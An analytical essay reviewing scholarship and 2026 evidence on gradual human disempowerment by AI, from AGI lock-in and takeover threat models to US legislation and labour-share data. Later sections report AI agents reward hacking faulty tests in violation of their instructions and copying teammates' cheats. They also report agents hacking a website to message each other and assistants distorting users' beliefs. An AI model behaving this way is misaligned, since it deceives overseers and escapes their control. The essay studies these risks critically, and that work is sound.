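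The comparison with newborn children is a good reply to a general fear of difference. It works less well for the gradual scenarios because a child, unlike the AI in those scenarios, will need other people and be roughly as strong as they are for life. The comparison also doesn't refute Carlsmith's more limited claim that people should expect poor treatment if agents indifferent to them hold nearly all the power.

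### Losing control of a good future

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they have agreed to it and it serves their interests. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activities. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

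Humans can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, they keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. The people of 2400 are in a similar position, and they may also be dominated. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom, on which someone who could interfere with you at will dominates you even if they never do.

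Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, and sets the gradual route aside. But he notes that many systems with modest goals could together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. He compares systems that each take a few resources to a swarm of locusts, which can strip a landscape. He also argues that machines have a motive to control people only while they need human labour or fear human resistance. If that is right, active domination might be temporary, and disenfranchisement is the loss most typical of a gradual process.

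Garfinkel's objection applies to some of these losses more than others. Past generations never had the power to choose the course of civilisation, so we would not be losing something they had if we lost that power. They did influence its course, because it depended on what people did, and they usually had some control over their own lives. An AI economy could permanently remove human influence over civilisation while leaving people some control over their own lives, or it could remove both.

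Bales leaves open whether disenfranchisement is bad if the future is good. He remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from the loss of democratic control. He also remarks that once AI systems existed and had moral status, it might be fair for them to have more influence than humans because of their numbers. It wouldn't follow that people should want to create such systems.

The question has also become practical. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects permanent rule by a benevolent AI, which they do not prefer but consider much better than extinction. Teslo also discusses a proposal by Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, to let a godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could be satisfied of that, and when most of humanity is supposed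 to have agreed.

Stipulating that the AI is good settles the first question, which is about risk, but not the second. Bales cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly AI would be our master, because people's freedom would depend on its continuing goodwill. How much this matters depends on how much weight self-government deserves compared with welfare, which thoughtful people disagree about. It seems a real loss, though a smaller one than extinction or misery. A handover that people had agreed to and could revoke would be closer to the coach's authority, but an irrevocable one would bind everyone born later, even if the first generation had agreed to it.

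### How much value would be missing anyway?

Calling drift a loss means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, which might not be very good either. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that even a rich future without any obvious catastrophe could miss most of the value available. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), their summary of the paper, compares achieving eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, or if the ship has good navigation and is heading the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the available value.

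A paper published by the research organisation Forethought measures the future's prospects by multiplying the chance that we survive this century with more than a near-worthless future by the expected value of the future if we do. An illustration from Forethought fits an 80% chance of survival in this sense and a surviving future that achieves on average 10% of what is possible, which gives an expected value of 8% of the maximum. Guaranteed survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. This ratio follows from the chosen inputs and is not an estimate of the real one.

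It is easier to see why the target might be narrow if the future's value is a product of many factors. A society that scored 80% on each of ten independent factors, such as how it treats animals or digital minds, would achieve about 11% of the possible value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* criticises this model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing, and for making the expected value absurdly small when there are hundreds of factors. Two hundred factors at 80% would give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of the possible value, which would make almost any attempt to improve the future more important than survival.

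A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world far better than ours, full of joy and freedom, might still achieve only a hundred-thousandth of the possible value. If an existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had, this world would count as one. That seems a reason to use the definition carefully when judging drift. Suppose a future run by humans would achieve 10% of the possible value and one shaped by AI drift would achieve 2%. We would lose 8 percentage points because of the drift, and the other 90 would be missing even without it.

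People can be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build machines that fly. In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a great future would come about as a by-product of self-interest. They think it more plausible that some people will come to care about what is good and bargain with everyone else to get it, though others could exploit these people by threatening to destroy what they value.

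That means disenfranchisement does harm beyond the loss of self-government, because people with nothing to offer can't bargain. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks it is far less clear how much people can do to make a surviving future better, and considers this the strongest argument against the whole approach. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. The ten million people of 2400 are comfortable, but they couldn't steer their society this way. Whether the machines around them would steer it towards such a future depends on values that nobody chose.

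## Would people notice in time and reverse it?

A sudden AI takeover would leave people almost no time to respond, but a slow loss of influence would give them years or decades. The slow loss becomes an existential catastrophe only if people fail to act in that time and can't regain their influence later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar distinction. Handing decisions to machines does not permanently disempower people who can still overrule the machines, replace them or change the institutions that use them.

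### Why going back gets harder

A society can come to depend on a system long before it wants to remove it. Suppose a government automates its tax office, courts and benefit payments, and going back would at first cost 1% of a year's national income. As the old offices close and other systems start to rely on the new ones, the cost doubles every two years, reaching 32% after ten years. Voters who would have paid 1% to remove a system they mildly disliked now need a much stronger reason, even though nobody has tried to protect it.

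Skills can disappear too. If a profession with 40-year careers stops recruiting, only about a quarter of its members will be left after 30 years, all within ten years of retirement. They would have to train successors while still doing the work. Societies can prevent this if they foresee it. The US Naval Academy, for example, resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, in case satellite positioning failed.

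These obstacles make recovery slow and expensive, but a determined population could still rebuild its offices and schools over a generation. It would have much less chance against a government that could ignore protest because its police and soldiers were automated. Even so, governments have always fallen eventually, because rulers die, make mistakes and lose wars. The loss would be permanent only if something stopped this from happening.

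### Could any arrangement last?

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) answers the objection that civilisation has always been in flux, so the effects of anything people do this century will eventually fade. MacAskill compares civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. He argues that people have failed to control the distant future because they die, can't fix the values of the next generation, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced technology could remove all these limits.

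*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes the main mechanism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task that people can. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It could train an AGI to enforce the constitution, and build all police and military robots to obey the same rules. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival powers could similarly enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty.

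Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later, most new beings would probably be AI systems. A dictator who could choose their preferences could make sure they never wanted to rebel, and so might not need to spy on anyone.

A regime doesn't need all these tools on its first day. If it can hold power for 10 years, it can use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether a regime can do this depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. A regime with a 10% chance of falling in every decade will almost certainly be gone within a thousand years. If the first period is a decade and each period is twice as long as the last, a regime with a 10% chance of falling in each period has a 35% chance of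 surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the risk also halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

MacAskill expects the variance in value across possible futures to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and others who take lock-in seriously have been less sure of it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in as one of the two weakest points in the blog's case that this century could be uniquely important, and calls its main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". The permanent constitution would also require people to know how to give an AGI a goal and make it keep that goal, so it is a danger mostly in worlds that have solved much of the alignment problem.

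### Drift needs change, and lock-in ends it

Lock-in would end value drift by stopping the competition, new ideas and shifting tastes that drive it. Until then, values might drift back. Most of the mechanisms MacAskill describes for lock-in also require someone who wants to control the future and has the power to do it. For example, people would have to write a permanent constitution, so it looks more like concentration of power than like a future nobody chose.

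Values might drift for decades without anyone planning it, until people gained the ability to design their successors and locked in whatever they happened to believe by then. Fear of further drift would give them a motive. MacAskill points out that leaving values open can seem reckless to anyone who worries that fascists might take over later. Bostrom's singleton would also lock in the results of drift if it ended harmful competition only after people had lost most of what they wanted to protect.

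Human influence could also be lost permanently while everything else kept changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply lock-in to individual features of the world, counting a feature as locked in once there is much less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out in the long run. Horses lost their place in transport a century ago and have not regained it, although vehicles have changed constantly since. Similarly, the firms in Critch's production web could keep replacing one another without ever needing people again. This version matters most for whether there is a separate risk, because it requires only that people never become strong enough to take back what they lost, with no need for a ruler or a lasting constitution.

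Space settlement could fix people's share of resources at whatever level it had reached by then. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first receives them can keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so settlement could begin soon after AI starts to accelerate technology. Suppose the stars are auctioned to the highest bidders in the earlier example, where firms without owners start with 5% of all capital and grow 4 percentage points a year faster than human wealth. People would get about 90% of the stars if the auction took place after 20 years, but only 5% after 148 years. If the stars were easy to defend, people's share of them would then neither shrink further nor recover.

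### Small harms and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis gives another reason why people might act too late. It holds that smaller harms build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

Her main example is the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Propaganda tailored to each person has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals can use household devices to attack power grids, and people censor themselves because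 they assume that someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People can't agree on what is happening because they have learnt to distrust everything they see, and governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

In the usual story of AI takeover, the trouble comes from a single superintelligence that can reach every important system. Kasirzadeh's version has many sources of trouble, each affecting only part of society, and the damage comes from how they combine. For example, a false report can mislead an automated trading system, whose losses then set off other systems. Beyond some threshold, a disturbance that society would once have absorbed brings down the whole network.

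Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world within weeks, but weaker evidence that a collapse could be irreversible, because most economies recovered within a few years.

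Her scenario is very different from a quiet loss of influence, although both are gradual. In the perfect storm, institutions stop working, whereas in the world of the trading firm and the board they may work better than ever while they stop serving people. People living through mass unemployment and blackouts would notice the problem but could no longer act together to fix it. In the quiet version, they could act together for a long time but might see no reason to.

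A collapse might return some influence to the survivors. Data centres need electricity and spare parts, so a world without working power grids would depend on human labour again, much as oil states needed taxpayers when their oil ran low. But the loss of human influence can still make a collapse more likely, because a society that has lost its human engineers will find it harder to repair a grid.

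### People who fight back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that both kinds of gradual scenario leave out resistance. He concentrates on the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. As he reads them, they include positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the risk, but no negative feedback to slow it down, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

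In Jedlička's view, people respond to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it is doing. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their say in government may organise before either happens.

People have organised against machines before. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on the use of AI, and some activists have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt AI training data. Jedlička notes that many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects a countermovement, in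 which employees, suppliers and investors who depend on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" opposed to "anti-AI radicals".

Psychology could lead people to resist AI or to support it. Reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that people feel someone is taking from them, could turn them against AI systems that watch or direct them. But people also become attached to machines. Jedlička describes a controlled study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. Adults who had grown up with such companions might campaign for AI.

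Countries also differ in how much they control their economies. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both the economy and public debate, and the United States has left much more to companies. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, which makes a "global and permanent" disempowerment less likely. Early political choices can have lasting effects. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others.

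The charge about feedback is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk includes temporary recoveries, and she calls for research on warning signs that negative feedback is about to fail. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt but expect automated security forces to suppress it. Still, neither account explains who would resist, when they would start or what would let them win, and Jedlička is right that the likelihood of the scenarios depends heavily on the answers.

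His examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and industrialisation continued. The railway gauges are, if anything, an example of lock-in. Differences between countries would protect human influence only if the countries that preserved it could survive competition with those that did not. That might require defence to be easier than attack.

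Reactance also depends on people feeling that they are losing something. A worker replaced by a machine will feel it at once, but someone whose vote matters slightly less every year while their income rises may not. Strikes, elections and soldiers' refusals become weaker as institutions stop needing people, so a revolt in the first decade would be much more likely to succeed than one in the fifth. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that past success in escaping technological traps may reflect survivorship bias.

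Jedlička's most useful idea is about when people would react to AI. The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI progress accelerates beyond human control. He uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that is caused by people expecting the technological singularity and is powerful enough to redirect AI development. If this reaction comes early, people will still have most of their influence when they need it.

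### The alarm of 2026

Something like an early reaction began in the United States in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a "remarkable shift" in policy to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a national framework for developing and deploying advanced AI.

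Public attention surged in September after resignations over safety at leading AI companies and a series of incidents. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists these incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board for one another. Irwin wrote on 4 September that politicians were still focused on other issues. By 15 September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators wanted a kill switch or a ban on superintelligence, but none of these bills had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the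 House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Both sides organised, as Jedlička predicted. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) write that by October 2026 the fund reported no new donations for the quarter, while funds that support AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Anthropic meanwhile circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

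*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that were in Congress by 4 December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

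These events are evidence that society is not passive. Within months of the first alarming model, voters, donors and politicians in both parties were demanding controls. But the events also show that demand can be slow to produce action, since eight months after April Congress had still not passed any of the three.

### Dangerous models or lost influence?

The proposals mostly concern what a model might do rather than how institutions use models, which is the main concern in gradual disempowerment. People would lose their influence in the organisations that deploy AI, and a system that passes every safety evaluation could still replace a ministry's staff or a newspaper's writers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported in June that the draft federal framework behind the FRONTIER Act focused on developers of the most powerful models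 and left most organisations that deploy AI outside its direct scope.

Legal definitions of catastrophe can also exclude a gradual loss of human control. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that state laws count death, serious injury or property damage as catastrophic only if it arises from a "single incident". That is close to Ord's requirement of a single decisive event. The draft federal framework dropped the phrase, so it could in principle cover harms that build up, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But it still required death, serious injury or property damage, so it would not cover a country whose elections no longer affected anything if everyone there was healthy and rich.

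*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act added catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors without human help. This addition still concerns loss of control of AI systems. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but not on a gradual loss of human influence.

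Some of the measures would help against both dangers. Limits on how fast capabilities grow would give workers, courts and voters more time to adapt, and a regulator with the power to block models could later acquire other duties. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and many separate bodies to watch particular sectors for harms that add up. The three proposals would provide much of the central oversight but little of the sector monitoring.

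Institutions can respond to slower harms when the victims are identifiable. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. A general loss of influence has no identifiable victims and produces nothing as vivid as a hacked website. The public response of 2026 is therefore good evidence that people will react to frightening models, but only weak evidence that they would react to useful models that slowly made people unnecessary.

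A kill switch could stop a rogue model that a company had just released. It would be much less useful against an obedient system that ran the hospitals, collected the taxes and paid the pensions, because people would lose those services when they used it. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". California's proposals in November also included emergency shutdowns.

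## What has been observed so far?

People would be more likely to act in time if they could see their influence shrinking. Nobody has measured this decline directly, but recent studies, official statistics and a few public experiments provide evidence on separate parts of the argument.

### Letting an assistant decide

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looks at whether people give up their own judgment when they use AI. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. The team had AI models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025.

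The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, press them to put jobs first when they care more about wildlife, or write a letter to the council for them that misstates their view. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for these harms, as none, mild, moderate or severe.

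| What the assistant might distort | A severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | A user trusts nobody else's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

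The last column also includes conversations where the potential was only moderate. Some of these users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300, or 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, a topic that made up roughly 40% of all use.

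The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. The model's ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a case could meet that standard even if the model rated it moderate and a person rated it severe.

The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the increase may partly reflect a change in who leaves ratings. For example, suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and 50 are complaints about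 simple errors. If better models halve the complaints, 5 of 75 are risky, and the rate rises from 5% to 6.7% although no conversation has become worse.

The users' ratings are the most worrying result. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, and so did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs, often users' own statements of regret, that users had judged or acted against their values. A thumbs up is a good example of Christiano's measurable proxies, because companies can collect it easily but it doesn't measure whether the conversation helped the user.

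Developers don't train models only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to guide training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgment, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. In this test, the preference model did not favor disempowering answers as strongly as raw ratings might, but it also did nothing to reduce them.

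The proposed link to gradual disempowerment is that teams whose AI steers their judgment, like the journalists in the earlier example, could outcompete people working alone. Small distortions may also add up, because acting on a false belief puts a person in circumstances that the belief helped create. The study tests only the start of this chain, since it followed conversations rather than people and included no competing teams. It acknowledges that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the harms it measured, and a worker with excellent judgment can still lose a job to a machine. Its definition also leaves out most lost skills, which are among the main reasons a society might find it hard to go back.

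### Hearing one's own beliefs repeated

Companies train AI assistants on human writing, the assistants' answers affect what people write next, and some of that writing goes into training later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback loop entrenches what users already believe, makes their beliefs less diverse, and may eventually lead a whole population to converge on false ones.

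The paper includes a Bayesian model, in which people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. A simplified example shows how the loop could mislead them. Suppose the available evidence makes a claim 60% likely, which is odds of 3 to 2. An AI model learns this from its users and repeats it to them, and they mistake the answer for independent evidence of the same strength. Their odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. The next AI model learns the stronger belief and repeats that, which raises the figure to 84%, and another round raises it to 96%, although nobody has found any new evidence.

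Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and with records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models. In the records, diversity dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. They describe this as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. The timing fits, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage them to use it for different tasks. The drop in diversity also doesn't show that users became more mistaken, since people also become more alike when they all learn something true. The paper leaves open how strongly people's curiosity and disagreement would counteract the loop.

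This evidence is relevant to Kulveit's reply to Davidson that whoever produces a society's culture can shape what people want. It suggests that AI can affect what a population talks about, perhaps within months. But the beliefs involved still spread through people, so the evidence doesn't test the stronger claim that ideas could spread among AI systems without people.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

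That claim now has some experimental support. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agent could respond honestly, by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

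When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was enough for most models. In OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

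Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to do it. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. However, once the tests had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

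In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

The habit of cheating didn't last well. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A culture can outlast its members only if they have some way to pass it on, and these agents had little more than the record in front of them. Their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learnt, were fixed throughout. The outcome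 might be different if companies trained new models on the accepted work of old ones.

The results partly support both Critch and Christiano in their dispute. Identical models behaved very differently alone and in groups, so testing systems one at a time can miss how they interact, as Critch would expect. But one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which fits Christiano's view that a good enough system would not go along with the group. This difference between models may not hold everywhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

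All the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted. The agents were breaking explicit instructions, so the experiments show misalignment spreading but provide little evidence about whether obedient systems would develop a culture of their own.

### A smaller share for workers

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for American employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, International Business Times reported in December. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is all income earned from production in the country, and it equals GDP apart from measurement errors. Kulveit and colleagues had put workers' share of GDP at about 60% in 2025, but the gap between the two figures does not necessarily mean that workers lost a sixth of their share in a year.

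The 49.6% figure and estimates near 60% measure different things. The 49.6% covers only employees. The national accounts count the earnings of a plumber who owns her business as profit, although most of that is payment for her work, and estimates near 60% usually include some income of this kind. The choice of total matters just as much. Employees received $15.75 trillion, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). That was 61.5% of national income ($25.61 trillion) but only about 51% of GDP (around $31 trillion). GDP is larger mostly because it includes depreciation, the wear and tear on buildings and machines, which national income leaves out.

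Changes in labour's share of output can only be compared fairly within a single series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to GDN Online. It was 54.6% a year earlier, and Fortune (2026) put the average for the decade at 55.6%. A fall of 1.7 percentage points in a year is large for a measure that normally changes slowly, but it is far smaller than a fall of ten points.

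It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. The share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes, which both predate today's AI. According to the Federal Reserve's figures, employees received 61.4% of national income in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 61.5% in the third quarter of 2025, so the share barely changed over almost three years of rapid AI adoption. Any effect of AI large enough to show in this measure must have come later.

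AI could also lower the headline figure, employees' share of gross income, without replacing any workers or cutting their pay. Suppose an economy has a gross income of 100, of which employees get 50, and depreciation is 18. Employees then get 50% of gross income and 61% of the 82 left after depreciation. Now companies build data centres whose chips wear out quickly, adding 2 to both gross income and depreciation. Employees still get 50, which is now 49% of gross income but still 61% of income after depreciation.

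If AI turns out to be responsible for much of the decline in labour's share of income, that will give some support to the first step in the economic argument, because we'd expect this share to fall if machines were taking over human work. But the income workers lose still goes to people who own shares and buildings. So far, the figures may indicate that power is concentrating in a smaller group of people, but they don't show income leaving human ownership.

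### Doctors who check less often

In a pilot that began earlier in 2026, Utah is testing how far doctors can step back from prescribing. A system built by Doctronic handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Under the plan described in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the system's output as it is produced for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Agreement rose to 97% after a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases. The sample was small, and doctors were still approving every renewal.

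A second pilot, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further by letting AI issue new prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne scan their face with an app from the company Nolla Health, which chooses from a fixed list of creams and other skin treatments. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case later. In the last stage, doctors review only a sample of cases and any that involve a side effect or that the system refers to a human. Accounts of the sample differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly review, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's figure of 10% of prescriptions each month.

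To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with doctors and no serious harm to any patient. These conditions are sensible, but they can't rule out rare problems. If none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Checking a sample of prescriptions won't find every mistake either. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%.

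People are giving up some oversight here, but deliberately, for a low-risk condition, and for a limited time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, states that the exemption is not an endorsement, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm. It is unclear whether federal law allows the pilot, since a state can waive only its own rules.

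The pressure to continue the pilot will come largely from patients. The app costs $4.99 a month and needs no appointment, and the head of Utah's AI office told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that people are unhappy with high prices, long waits and a shortage of health workers. The company's medical adviser would like to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary infections. If it works well, this would probably be good for patients. It would be relevant to gradual disempowerment only if Utah later wanted to stop and couldn't, for instance because too few doctors still did this work. Utah still has its dermatologists, and after two months nobody can know whether that will happen.

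### A conference that wants authors to understand their papers

The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, believes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes the committee's experimental response. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

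A group of theory faculty has asked universities to make a similar change. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

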